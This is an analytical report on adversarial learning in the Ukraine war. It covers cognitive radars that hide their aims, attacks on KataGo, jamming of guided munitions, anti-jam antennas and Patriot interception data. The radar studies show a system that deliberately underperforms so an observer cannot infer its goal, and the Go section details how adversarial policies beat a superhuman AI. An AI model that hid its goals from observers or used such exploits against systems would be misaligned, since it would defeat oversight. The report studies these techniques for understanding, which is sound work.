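A radar's designers can make it respond slightly below its best, so that its behaviour fits its real aim less well. Suppose a radar responds to each probe with two amounts, and its score is the sum of their square roots. Its best response to the probe (1, 2) is about (0.67, 0.17), which scores 1.225. If it answered both (1, 2) and (2, 1) with (0.33, 0.33), it would score 1.155 each time, less than 6% lower. An observer would see the same response to both probes and learn little about how the radar weighs the two amounts.

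Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *Meta-Cognition. An Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Cognitive Radars*, simulated less extreme versions of this trade-off. Their work had funding from the arms company Lockheed Martin and from US Army and Air Force research offices. The simulated observer sent 20 random probes and measured the responses with noise, while the radar divided its effort among three items. A weight set how much the radar cared about confusing the observer compared with its own performance. These are the results for an observer who accepts a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting a goal-seeking radar:

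| Weight on confusing the observer | Chance that the radar's true aim fails the observer's test | Radar's loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 68% | 0.043 |
| 10,000 | 74% | 0.077 |
| 100,000 | 93% | 0.05 |

The loss is measured in the same units as the radar's score. The best possible score for a single probe in this set-up is between about 0.9 and 1.7, so a loss of 0.05 is small. Complete confusion required a larger loss. With observers who accepted a 10% or 20% risk, the true aim failed every time at the highest weight, but the radar lost 0.3 or 0.4. The individual figures are rough. For instance, the loss falls between the last two rows of the table even though the confusion increases, perhaps because the search method finds only locally best solutions.

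The percentages show only how often the radar's true utility function would fail the test. The observer might still find another function that passes and so misjudge the radar's aim, which could be more useful to the radar's owner than the observer having no idea.

How much performance a radar has to give up to hide its goal depends on what the goal is. *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2022), by the same three researchers, simulated 50 probes without noise. A radar whose score was a sum of squares had to deviate from its best response about a tenth as far as one whose score was a sum of square roots.

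Some of the assumptions favour the radar. It knows which test the observer is using and how noisy the observer's measurements are. It also receives the probes as a batch and can plan all its responses together, whereas a real radar would have to respond to each manoeuvre as it happened. Most importantly, the observer doesn't suspect anything. The researchers don't analyse what would happen if it did, which they say would require game theory. A suspicious observer might, for example, stage a serious threat to see whether the radar still held back.

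### Finding errors in a superhuman program

Knowing a system's aim often isn't enough to defeat it. A defender already knows that an attack drone is trying to hit something, but also needs to know when it will miss. Games are a good place to study this because researchers can play thousands of rounds and count the results.

KataGo is a free Go program that plays far better than any human. It learned mainly by playing against itself. A neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then examines possible continuations. The number of positions it examines, known as visits, measures how much computation it uses for each move.

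In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program purely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacking program could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. The researchers call this gray-box access, which provides considerably more information than watching games.

The researchers' first attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The attack won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without look-ahead. Training the attack took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The researchers then added a simple rule about when KataGo may pass, and the attack lost all of its next 1,000 games.

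Researchers trained a new attacker against the corrected version of KataGo, and it found a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The new attack won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above human level. Even at ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the attack won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The attacker was generally bad at Go and lost to amateurs.

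One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick by studying records of the games. Without help from a computer, he then won more than 90% of his online games against a highly ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other people used the trick against several other Go programs. The attacking program itself won only 6.1% of games against one of these, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against another, ELF OpenGo. It had apparently learned details specific to KataGo rather than the general idea that the human players had understood.

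An army may need much more access to a system to find a weakness than to use it. The researchers needed to run KataGo as often as they liked to find the ring trick, but a person could then use it after reading some game records. A country that found such a flaw in a captured system could explain it to allies who had never seen the software.

### Why the flaw was hard to remove

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The original attack soon stopped working, and it won none of 50 games against one version from May 2023. But the attacker was trained further against the improved program and won again with a slightly different ring.

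Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions and tried defences of their own, including a simulated arms race in which they trained the attacker and the defender in turn for nine rounds. The table shows how new or retrained ring attacks did against successive versions. The first two rows come from Wang and colleagues and the rest from Tseng and colleagues.

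| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence against rings | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, also trained on newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The defences helped. The attacker won less often even though it was using new attacks, and KataGo was harder to beat when it looked further ahead. But a program this strong should not lose 42% of its games to a trick that a novice can learn to avoid. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, beat the final version from the arms race in 81% of games at 512 visits. Another attack, unrelated to rings, got KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version, also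 at 512 visits.

Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, and ring attacks beat that version too. They suspect that self-play training causes the weakness. A program that plays only against itself is unlikely to learn about situations it would never create.

More recent work suggests that the problem extends beyond Go. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an attacker eventually won more than half its games against programs from every training method compared. Programs trained against a varied set of opponents did better against the attacker than those trained alone. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), on a digital card game, reports two programs that were closely matched against each other but 28 points apart against a learner trained to exploit them. The size of the gap is uncertain because each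 program had only one such run, but it suggests that ordinary results are a poor guide to how exploitable a system is. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports a similar gap. A program earned a reward of 240 when it played with copies of itself, but 4.6 with another player found by a search for its weaknesses.

Self-play can also make a program harder to exploit. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained an agent to play Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. An opponent trained to exploit an early version won about 1.0 units per round against it, but only about 0.25 against later versions, which had trained for longer.

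### Attacks with less access

An attacker who cannot run the target's network usually trains an imitation of it and looks for flaws in the imitation, hoping that the target shares them. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that building the imitation requires records of both what the target sensed and what it did. The resulting attacks are also unreliable because they can fit the imitation too closely and then work badly on the real target, as *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

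Recordings of a system can sometimes be enough to build an attack on it. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes attacks built from recordings of robot controllers' behaviour, without any chance to try inputs on the controllers themselves. This is closer to the position of an army that has only watched an enemy system. But the attacks work by altering the robot's sensor readings, which an army can do to an enemy drone only in limited ways, such as with camouflage, decoys or spoofing.

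### What is different in war

Nobody appears to have published a test of Krishnamurthy's method on a real radar, or an attack like the one on KataGo against a fielded weapon. Both would be much harder in war, partly because of the number of observations they need. If a drone's detector fails in 5% of attacks under certain conditions, an army has to watch 59 attacks under those conditions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Estimating the failure rate takes many more. After 30 attacks, a measured hit rate of 50% could easily be off by 18 percentage points in either direction. Even with 1,000 games between two programs under identical conditions, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* could measure a win rate only to within about 3 percentage points.

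An army also seldom knows what the enemy system sensed, whereas both players in Go can see the board, and the basic radar theory assumes that both sides measure the probe accurately. From the footage of the Lancet that veered into debris, for example, an observer can't tell what the drone's camera was showing, and an operator, the wind or a damaged fin might have caused the turn. Published footage is also unrepresentative, because each side tends to release the attacks that worked. And a radar crew may override the software, leaving the observer to study a mixture of human and machine decisions.

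Capturing the software would remove most of these difficulties. If Russian engineers did get into the Hornet drone's software, they have the kind of gray-box access that made the KataGo attacks possible.

A radar's software may change while an enemy is studying it. Afriat's test assumes that the radar has the same goal throughout, so an update halfway through the observations could make a consistent radar look inconsistent. Krishnamurthy's monograph includes a method for tracking a goal that changes over time, but it requires detailed data on how the radar is learning, which an enemy would rarely have.

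In Go, each retrained defender could beat the previous attacker in more than 95% of games. An army that regularly updated its drones might likewise make many of the enemy's specific tricks useless. But KataGo still had a general weakness to rings of stones in May 2024, about a year and a half after its developer began training it against them. New attackers found that weakness again with a fraction of the computing power that had gone into KataGo.

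## How did Russian forces learn to defeat satellite-guided weapons?

In 2023 Russian forces made several American weapons much less accurate, apparently without needing to examine the internal workings of most of them. The best-documented case is Excalibur, a 155 mm artillery shell that Ukrainian crews fired at targets about 24 to 39 km away. The crew enters the target's coordinates before firing, and the shell steers using an inertial system that GPS continually corrects. Excalibur, like the other Western weapons in this section, predates the current wave of military AI.

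Ukrainian researchers collected data on nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023 on the Kherson, Kharkiv and Bakhmut fronts. The hit rate fell from 55% in January to 6% in August, according to Kyiv Post's summary of a New York Times report. The cost of each successful strike rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million. In May 2024 The Washington Post, which had obtained confidential Ukrainian assessments, reported that Ukraine had abandoned the shell and that the United States had stopped supplying it about six months earlier.

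### How reliable the Excalibur figures are

According to the Ukrainian assessments, crews fired far fewer shells in the later months, and nobody observed where many of them landed. Small numbers alone can't explain the fall in the hit rate. Even if observers had seen only 50 shells land in August, three of them on target, the true hit rate would probably have been between 1% and 17%. The unobserved shells are a bigger problem, because Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine* describes the figures as the share of confirmed hits. If the researchers counted unobserved shells as misses, the rate would have fallen whenever fewer drones were overhead, even if accuracy hadn't changed.

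Some crews may also have made mistakes. Excalibur needs time-consuming calculations and programming, and Kyiv Post suggests that hurried crews may have skipped steps or entered the wrong target height. It also notes that neither newspaper said how close a shell had to land to count as a hit. The reported costs don't quite match the hit rates either. At a constant price per shell, a ninefold fall in the hit rate should make each hit nine times as expensive, but the reported cost per hit rose only about sixfold.

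The Ukrainian assessments blame GPS jamming. *Electronic warfare* (2023), an Economist report, says Russia was more likely jamming the radar fuze, which tells the shell when to explode. That might help explain why guided shells from other Western countries also became less effective, including some that don't use GPS. The report also quotes a Western official who said in the summer of 2023 that Excalibur was hitting its targets again. The Ukrainian figure for July, however, was 7%.

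How quickly Excalibur's hit rate fell is also uncertain. Patt (2024) told a US congressional committee in *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt* that it had dropped from 70% to 6% in six weeks, citing Jack Watling of RUSI. The Ukrainian data show a fall over seven months. In most accounts, though, Excalibur went from hitting more than half the time to hardly ever.

### Bombs that missed by a kilometre

The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM) is a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one. Ukraine received a version that can glide up to 80 km. According to RUSI's *Jamming JDAM*, a bomb with the kit should land within 5 metres of its target with GPS and within 30 metres without it. Ukraine began using the bombs in February 2023, and within weeks some were missing by 20 metres to 1.2 km. Leaked Pentagon documents from that spring said jamming might have caused four of nine strikes to miss.

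Losing GPS alone shouldn't cause an error of a kilometre, but the 30-metre figure applies only to flights of up to 100 seconds, and only if the aircraft gives the bomb a precise starting position. An 80 km glide takes more than four minutes even at the speed of sound, and Ukraine's Soviet-designed fighters may not have been able to supply a precise enough position. The American fix supports this explanation, since it ensured the bomb had a good GPS signal before release. False signals could also have caused some of the largest errors.

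Ukraine received improved JDAM kits in May 2023. Russia stepped up its countermeasures over the summer, and JDAM's hit rate reached its lowest point in July. Unlike Excalibur, JDAM never became useless. Its hit rate was above 60% for much of the year, and Ukraine kept using it.

The Ground Launched Small Diameter Bomb, or GLSDB, did worse. It combines a small glide bomb, the GBU-39, with a rocket so that ground forces can fire it. Nearly 90% of the GBU-39s that Ukrainian aircraft dropped hit their targets, but Ukrainian officials said the ground-launched version was ineffective. In April 2024 William LaPlante, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said an adapted weapon had failed for reasons including jamming and logistical problems. He didn't name it, but experts said he meant the GLSDB.

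### Jamming or interception?

The hit rate of GMLRS rockets, which Ukraine fires from American HIMARS launchers, fell from close to 70% in 2022 to around 30% in 2023 and 2024, and often to close to 8% in 2025, according to RUSI, which used data from Ukraine's armed forces. RUSI attributes the decline to Russian air defences learning to track and shoot down the rockets. Ukrainian officials who spoke to The Washington Post blamed jamming. One said it had made HIMARS "completely ineffective" by the second year of the war, while others still considered the rockets effective but said jamming could make them miss by 15 metres or more.

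The hit rate can't settle the matter, because it combines two things:

hit rate = share of rockets that get through × share of those that land accurately

A hit rate of 8% could mean that 80% of the rockets got through and 10% of those landed accurately, or that 10% got through and 80% of those were accurate. An intercepted rocket breaks up in the air, while a jammed one leaves a crater in the wrong place, so someone watching the target by drone could tell which had happened. One Ukrainian battalion commander watched by drone as every rocket in a strike near Bakhmut missed, which suggests jamming, though wrong coordinates would have looked the same.

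Russia also tends to protect the same important sites with both jammers and interceptors. If jamming sends a rocket towards an empty field, the air defence crew can save its missiles for other rockets. RUSI calls electronic warfare a critical component of Russia's air defences but leaves it for a later study, so its figures don't show that jamming mattered little. Ukraine's choice of targets also affects the rate. RUSI says good intelligence, electronic warfare and the right mix of weapons can raise it again.

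### What a miss tells the defender

The defender usually sees the result of a strike better than the attacker does. Ukrainian crews needed a drone overhead to see where an Excalibur shell landed, but Russian soldiers could walk to the crater. If a jammer was running and the shell landed far from the headquarters it was presumably aimed at, the jammer may have worked. If the shell landed close by, the Russians could try more power or put a second jammer on another side. Even a rough record of these results would show which arrangements worked.

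Russian forces could defeat satellite-guided weapons without capturing a shell, because GPS frequencies are public and Russia already had suitable jammers. One of them, the Zhitel, reportedly transmits at 10 kW. RUSI's rough calculation implies that, 30 km from the jammer, its signal is still more than ten million times as strong as the GPS signal. Russian forces set up jammers around headquarters and other fixed targets. They also placed about one large electronic warfare system along every 10 km of the front, according to a RUSI estimate cited by the Kyiv Independent.

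To jam the fuze, Russian forces would have needed to know what it transmits. They could have recorded the signal with a receiver near the target as a shell came in, although an unexploded shell would have made the work easier. The public accounts don't show whether Russia had an unexploded shell.

Ukraine also learned from its own misses, and several of its responses needed no Russian equipment. Crews attacked known jammers with drones before firing HIMARS. The military command asked for M26 rockets, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and are unguided, so jamming has no effect on them. A RAND engineer quoted by Online.UA also suggested changing when and where crews fire.

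A jammer can be located when it transmits. The Economist reports that the United States was sending Ukraine maps of jamming activity 32 times a day. It also reports that Russia had pulled many of its best jammers back from the front, which left gaps. According to Kyiv Post, the United States also planned to supply JDAMs with an add-on seeker that homes in on GPS jammers.

Better receivers offer only partial protection. Receivers for M-code, the encrypted military GPS signal, are about eight times harder to jam than civilian ones, according to Dana Goward of the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation. A jamming signal weakens with the square of distance in open air, so if "eight times" refers to power, a jammer that worked from 30 km would have to come within about 11 km. That reduction in range doesn't help much against a jammer placed next to the target. Encryption also keeps out most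 false signals, but an expert told RUSI that an enemy could record the real signal and rebroadcast it, stronger and slightly altered.

### How an antenna cancels a jammer

A more effective defence is a controlled reception pattern antenna, which has several elements. It works because jamming and satellite signals usually come from different directions. GPS World's *Anti-jam technology* describes a British unit that, as early as 1984, could defeat three jammers at once.

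The simplest version has two elements. Suppose they are about 9.5 cm apart, half the wavelength of the main GPS signal, and a jammer stands on the horizon in line with them. Its waves reach the second element half a wavelength late, so a crest at one element coincides with a trough at the other, and adding the two outputs cancels the jamming signal. A signal from a satellite directly overhead reaches both elements at the same moment, so adding the outputs strengthens it. For a jammer in another direction, the electronics shift the timing of one output before adding the two.

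With N elements, the condition for cancelling one jammer is

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_N a_N = 0

Here each a describes how the jammer's wave arrives at one element, and each w is a weight, the change in timing and strength that the electronics apply to that element's output. Each additional jammer adds another such equation. There are N weights, but multiplying them all by the same number makes no difference, so only N − 1 can be chosen freely, and the antenna can cancel signals from at most N − 1 directions. If N jammers transmit from N different directions, the only solution in general is to set every weight to zero, and then the receiver can't pick up the satellite signals either.

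Satellite signals are so faint that any strong signal is probably interference. The electronics can therefore suppress jamming without locating the jammers, by adjusting the weights to make the total output as weak as possible while keeping the antenna on.

*Single-Antenna-Based GPS Antijamming Method Exploiting Polarization Diversity* (2020) notes that added frequency filters can remove jammers beyond this limit if each transmits on a single frequency. But according to *Complexity-Scalable Direct Geolocation and Cancellation of Terrestrial GNSS Jammers* (2026), this kind of cancellation works only over a narrow band of frequencies and is sensitive to small errors in matching the elements. Cancelling signals from a direction also blocks reception from that part of the sky, which may leave the receiver with fewer than the four satellites it needs.

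Spoofing can get past an antenna that detects interference only by its strength. In *GNSS Jammer and Spoofer Mitigation via Multi-Antenna Processing*, Elmiger, Marti and Studer (2025) explain that many anti-jamming methods fail against interference that imitates a real satellite. Their method checks whether the directions of the signals fit the distances the receiver has measured. This exposes a single spoofer because its signals all come from one place, while real satellites are spread across the sky. The method worked in extensive simulations of civilian GPS, but on a real weapon it would also have to cope with vibration and rapid turns.

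### Kometa against Lima

Kometa is a Russian family of these antennas. Safronov (July 2023) reported in *Kometa* that the antennas were making Russian drones much harder to jam and that Russia had begun fitting them to glide bombs. Glide bombs are ordinary bombs with added wings and guidance, much like JDAM.

In early 2024 Russian engineers fitted the bombs with an eight-element Kometa antenna, according to Trench Art's *To Deflect Russia's 'Miracle' Glide-Bombs, a Ukrainian Team Invented a New Jammer*. Night Watch, a Ukrainian electronic warfare unit, responded with what its commander called eight-fold jamming from its Lima system. This is consistent with the rule above, since eight elements can cancel jamming from only seven directions. The commander, who uses the call sign Alchemist, said no glide bombs landed within about 230 metres of a target in the areas Lima covered.

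This worked around cities and power stations, where Ukraine could place jammers on all sides. At the front, Ukraine could jam only from its own side, and an eight-element antenna should be able to cancel most of that jamming. Night Watch then built Lima Focus, which sends a concentrated signal from one direction. Its design is secret. Its signal may be too powerful for the antenna to cancel completely, but Alchemist also said his team had studied the bombs and reverse-engineered a technical protocol. An expert quoted by Charter97 in March 2025 said Lima transmits false positions and exploits a software error in the Kometa-M receiver.

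Finding a software error like that would normally require a captured receiver. Russian bombs that Ukraine had sent off course, or that had failed to explode, could provide one. Wreckage probably mattered much more here than in Russia's jamming of Excalibur.

Russia improved the antenna again in early 2025, and the new Kometa made the existing versions of Lima ineffective, according to *Ukraine's latest defense against Russian missiles* (Melkozerova, 2026). Ukrainian engineers took three months to develop Lima Quant, which combines spoofing with new high-frequency signals designed to confuse the Kometa. The new antenna was probably the twelve-element one. Militarnyi's *Russia Begins Equipping Aerial Bombs with 12-Channel Kometa Antennas* describes one from the wreck of a glide bomb, with a production date of April 2025.

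The table adds finds from Militarnyi's *How Shahed Locks Onto Targets* and *More Resistant to Electronic Warfare*, UNITED24 Media, the munitions database OSMP (2025), and *Russia Putting Anti-Jam Antennas on Foam Decoys for Shaheds* (2026). The last column applies the N − 1 rule.

| Date | Russian weapon | Elements | Most directions it can cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Glide bomb | 8 | 7 |
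| October 2024 | Shahed-136 attack drone | 4 | 3 |
| January 2025 | Drone with a Chinese-made antenna | 16 | 15 |
| April 2025 | Glide bomb | 12 | 11 |
| September 2025 | Gerbera drone | 4 or 6 | 3 or 5 |
| November 2025 | UMPB-5R, a jet-powered glide bomb | 16 | 15 |
| May 2026 | Gerbera drone | 12 | 11 |

The number of antenna elements doesn't rise steadily, partly because different weapons carry different antennas. But the better antennas have spread to cheaper weapons. The Gerbera is a foam drone that Russia often uses as a decoy, to make Ukraine waste its air defence missiles. When one was found with a twelve-element antenna, a Ukrainian expert took it as a sign that the Kometa factory had increased production, since a year earlier even glide bombs had to wait three to five months for antennas. Harxon, a Chinese company whose antennas reportedly reach Russia disguised as equipment for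 farm machinery, has unveiled a 32-element model, according to Militarnyi's *Supplier of CRPA Antennas for Russian Drones Unveils New 32-Element Model*.

When Russia adds elements to its antennas, Ukraine has to jam from more directions. Alchemist said that the twelve-element Kometa needed twelve-fold coverage. Cascade Systems, the company that makes Lima, estimates that protecting a major city takes 30 to 100 units at up to €58,000 each. By May 2026 it had supplied more than 400 units, which it says jammed 20,500 Shahed drones in 18 months. The manufacturer's figure doesn't show how many of those drones missed. Russia's repeated upgrades are better evidence that the jamming works, because Russia would have little reason to pay for more complicated antennas if it didn't.

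Russia has also extended the range of its glide bombs. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine learned how to jam Russian bombs* suggests that this may help them against jamming as well as keep the aircraft that drop them safer. The UMPB-5R can fly 100 to 150 km, so Russia can choose from more targets, including places without jammers. But if a bomb loses its satellite signal early in such a long flight, its inertial system has more time to drift.

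### Steering without satellites

Inertial navigation can't be jammed, but its errors grow during flight. Melkozerova puts the error for Russian long-range weapons at about 2 km for every 100 km flown. Better equipment drifts much less. Missile Matters' *Can Ukraine Jam Russian Ballistic Missiles?* cites an estimate that half of the 9M720 missiles fired 300 km on inertial guidance alone would land within 200 metres of the target. It also notes that a brief loss of satellite signals matters little if the missile picks them up again in time to correct its course. A jammer therefore has to cover a long stretch of the flight, because the weapon may need only one good position shortly before impact.

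Some weapons can find their position without satellites. The British Storm Shadow cruise missile, which Ukraine uses, compares the terrain below it with a stored map, and Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that this made it less vulnerable to jamming. Russian forces can still shoot it down, and RUSI says they often intercept more than half of the Storm Shadows and similar weapons in a salvo.

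The Belfer Center's *Navigating Without GPS* (2026) describes weaknesses in these methods too. Terrain matching, which the United States fielded in 1983, works through cloud but poorly over flat ground. Matching camera images with stored pictures, which dates back to the Tomahawk cruise missile of 1986, can fail because of cloud or changes in light or season. Magnetic navigation compares local variations in the Earth's magnetic field with a map, but no sufficiently detailed global map is publicly available. The report recommends combining several methods so that one can take over when another fails.

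Russia already combines cameras with satellite navigation in drones such as the Shahed MS and the V2U. To mislead a drone that navigates by camera, a defender would need to learn which landmarks it uses and in what conditions its navigation fails, perhaps by noting the weather and ground cover each time one goes off course.

Learning to mislead camera-guided drones would take longer than learning to jam GPS. Stored images from a captured drone, like those Ukrainian experts found in the Molniya, would shorten the work considerably. Hit rates over time have been published for Excalibur but not for camera-guided drones, so we can only guess how quickly defenders are learning to mislead them.

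## Did Russian missiles change in response to how Patriot performed?

Ukraine's air force says Patriot, an American air defence system, is the only system in the country that can stop an Iskander-M, Russia's main ballistic missile. In 2025 US and Ukrainian officials said Russia had improved its missiles and Patriot was struggling to stop them. The public evidence doesn't establish that Russia made these improvements by studying Patriot in action, partly because interception figures are much harder to interpret than they look.

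A ballistic missile climbs on a rocket motor, then dives at several times the speed of sound. Patriot's radar tracks it, software predicts its path, and the battery launches an interceptor towards the point where the two should meet. Defenders have minutes and sometimes only seconds to do this, according to Associated Press' *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026). Ukraine's two main kinds of interceptor are the PAC-3, which has to hit the target directly, and the older PAC-2 GEM-T, which explodes near it. Russia fires the Iskander-M, the similar North Korean KN-23, and the Kinzhal, an air-launched missile derived from the Iskander.

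### What officials reported

The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) blamed Patriot's difficulty intercepting ballistic missiles in Ukraine on "recent Russian tactical improvements", including enhancements that let missiles change course and manoeuvre. TWZ's *Ukraine's Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles* quotes the assessment from an inspector general's report of August 2025. The report's two examples are 28 June, when Ukraine shot down one of seven ballistic missiles, and 9 July, when it shot down or suppressed seven of 13.

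Both examples need qualification. *Russians attacked Ukraine with record 537 air assets overnight* (Petrenko, 2025) gives the air force's list for the June attack, which also includes four Kinzhals, none of them reported shot down. Counting those, Ukraine would have shot down one missile of 11. *Biggest attack since full-scale invasion began* (Romanenko, 2025) lists the 13 missiles of 9 July as seven cruise missiles and six Kinzhals. Hromadske's *Ukraine neutralizes 718 targets in Russia's overnight onslaught* reports that Ukraine shot down all seven cruise missiles and gave no information about the Kinzhals. The seven missiles shot down were therefore apparently all cruise missiles, which fly like pilotless aircraft and which systems other than Patriot can stop. The main target was Lutsk, in the north-west, and it is unclear whether a Patriot battery was close enough to fire.

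Yurii Ihnat, the Ukrainian air force's spokesman, said in May that the path of a missile that manoeuvres instead of just falling is harder for Patriot's software to predict. He also said that the modified missiles carried radar decoys, and that interception had become more difficult but not impossible. Public accounts don't describe Patriot's software as a trained AI model, but a model that had learned to predict flight paths from earlier attacks would probably have the same difficulty if the paths changed.

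The Moscow Times' *Russia Upgrades Missiles to Evade Ukraine’s Patriot Defenses* (2025) summarises an October 2025 Financial Times report that Ukraine's interception rate had fallen from 37% in August to 6% in September, although Russia launched fewer missiles. The report used air force data compiled by the Centre for Information Resilience in London. Officials said that missiles now dived steeply or turned sharply near their targets. A Western official said the fall in interceptions was the first sign of an upgrade, so the fall can't also confirm one. The late turns are separate evidence, but nobody appears to have published radar tracks that show them.

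The ability to manoeuvre wasn't new either. A Russian engineering association wrote in 2019 that the Iskander constantly changes its trajectory, especially while accelerating and approaching the target. Russia may have improved this ability, or may only have begun using it more often.

### What the interception figures show

RUSI's *Iskander* examines a much longer record, compiled by the Ukrainian researcher Petro Ivaniuk. The record covers 939 Iskander and Kinzhal missiles fired between September 2022 and 24 October 2025, of which Ukraine intercepted 227. The table compares figures from this analysis with those from the Financial Times.

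| Period | Missiles counted | Fired | Intercepted | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 to 24 October 2025 | Iskander, Kinzhal | 939 | 227 | 24% | RUSI |
| Start of 2025 up to the summer | Iskander, KN-23 | 128 | 20 | 16% | RUSI |
| June to September 2025 | Iskander, KN-23 | 179 | 67 | 37% | RUSI |
| August 2025 | Ballistic missiles | Not given | Not given | 37% | The Moscow Times |
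| September 2025 | Ballistic missiles | Not given | Not given | 6% | The Moscow Times |
| 1 to 24 October 2025 | Iskander | 78 | 14 | 18% | RUSI |

The figures for summer 2025 don't fit together well. If the interception rate was 37% in August and 6% in September, it could have averaged 37% from June to September only if the rate for June and July was higher than August's. Different counting rules may explain some of this, since RUSI's summer figure leaves out Kinzhals. Still, the DIA's warning covered April to June, and Ihnat's complaint dates from May. The interception rate in RUSI's data then more than doubled, which is hard to explain if an upgrade was already defeating Patriot in the spring.

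### Why the average misleads

Ukraine tends to stop either most of the missiles in an attack or none. It intercepted none in 273 of the 345 attacks that RUSI examined, and all or most in only 18. The pattern was the same in the summer of 2025, when Ukraine intercepted no ballistic missiles in 36 of 50 attacks and six engagements accounted for 52 of the 67 interceptions. Ukraine stopped all eight missiles in one of those engagements and 17 of 27 in another. Without those two, the summer's interception rate would be 29% instead of 37%.

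Ukraine failed to stop any missiles in 72% of attacks that summer. The average attack involved between three and four missiles. If each missile had had an independent 37% chance of being stopped, Ukraine would have failed to stop any in only about one in five attacks of that size. Even if every attack had consisted of a single missile, the figure would have been 63%.

Whether interceptions are independent of each other matters to anyone planning an attack. Suppose Russia fires three missiles at a target, and each has a 37% chance of being intercepted. If those chances are independent, all three will fail only about 5% of the time. If the defence stops either the whole group or none of it, all three will fail 37% of the time, although the average interception rate is the same. RUSI argues that Russia can tolerate this uncertainty in Ukraine because it can attack again. In a war with NATO,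 it would need to be sure of destroying certain targets early.

Clustering also makes a month with few interceptions less informative. Ukraine intercepted at least one missile in 14 of the summer's 50 attacks. At that rate, a month with only five attacks would have about a one in five chance of no interceptions, even if neither side had changed anything.

The national rate also includes missiles that Patriot had no chance to intercept. RUSI counts only six Patriot batteries in Ukraine. Army Recognition's *How the US-made Patriot has become Ukraine’s last line of defense* (2026) reports that a single brigade had shot down more than 140 ballistic missiles by January 2026. If that count and RUSI's 227 cover roughly the same missiles, that brigade made more than half of the country's interceptions.

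Ukraine's national interception rate can fall without any change in the missiles or in Patriot if Russia aims a smaller share of its missiles at protected places. For example, if Patriot stops 60% of the missiles that come within its reach, and half of all missiles come within reach, the national rate is 30%. If only a fifth come within reach, the rate is 12%. According to RUSI, Russia changed its targets in 2025, concentrating on training sites in areas such as Sumy, Poltava and Kropyvnytskyi. If those areas had less protection than Kyiv, this change alone would have lowered the rate.

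RUSI therefore looked separately at places known to have a Patriot launcher, such as Kyiv and Odesa. The interception rate in defended areas fell to 15% in 2024, and around Odesa it did not exceed 30% in any month of 2025. This is better evidence of a real decline than the national figures. But a battery that is present may still be unable to fire because it has run out of interceptors or its radar is facing another way.

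RUSI's figure of 593 missiles getting through is also puzzling, because 939 minus 227 is 712. The 593 may be the missiles in the 273 attacks where Ukraine intercepted nothing. If so, Ukraine stopped about two-thirds of the missiles in the remaining attacks. That rate overstates Patriot's performance, because it excludes every attack in which Patriot fired and missed everything.

### A steeper dive

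RUSI considers three explanations for the decline. One is that Russia has been firing the Iskander on a higher, steeper path. The missile normally flies fairly low, reportedly no higher than about 50 km, but the Russian news agency TASS reported that one reached 100 km in a 2017 exercise on a flight of only 140 km. A higher path takes the missile through thinner air, so it loses less speed to drag. RUSI also cites the energy the missile gains as it falls, but the motor had to supply that energy during the climb, so the gain comes from the reduced drag.

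A faster missile can turn with more force. The force depends on the dynamic pressure of the air:

q = ½ρv²

where ρ is the density of the air and v the missile's speed. The missile turns by pushing air aside. At twice the speed it meets twice as much air each second, and it pushes that air aside twice as fast, so the force is four times as great. A steeper path would hardly double the speed, but even a 20% gain gives 44% more force.

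The faster missile follows the same curve in less time, which leaves the interceptor less time to correct. The curve is the same because the radius of a turn is v² divided by the sideways acceleration, and v² and the acceleration rise by the same factor. In half a second, a missile moves about 12 metres off its line at a sideways acceleration of ten times gravity, and about 49 metres at forty times gravity. Air density at 20 km is only about 7% of its value at sea level, so the missile can turn hardest in the last seconds of its dive.

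The steeper path reduces the missile's range, but most of the training sites were within 150 to 200 km of Russian-held territory, close enough to reach anyway. RUSI's main objection is that the PAC-3 should be able to follow an Iskander through a sharp turn, because it is highly manoeuvrable and has intercepted much faster test targets. The GEM-T may be more vulnerable to such turns. RUSI considers the explanation plausible but uncertain.

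This explanation also differs from the official one. Ihnat and the DIA described missiles that no longer follow a ballistic path, whereas RUSI describes an almost purely ballistic arc with harder turns at the end. A steeper path wouldn't show that Russia had learned much about Patriot, because a crew can program one without any data on the system and may choose it just because the target is near.

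### Better decoys

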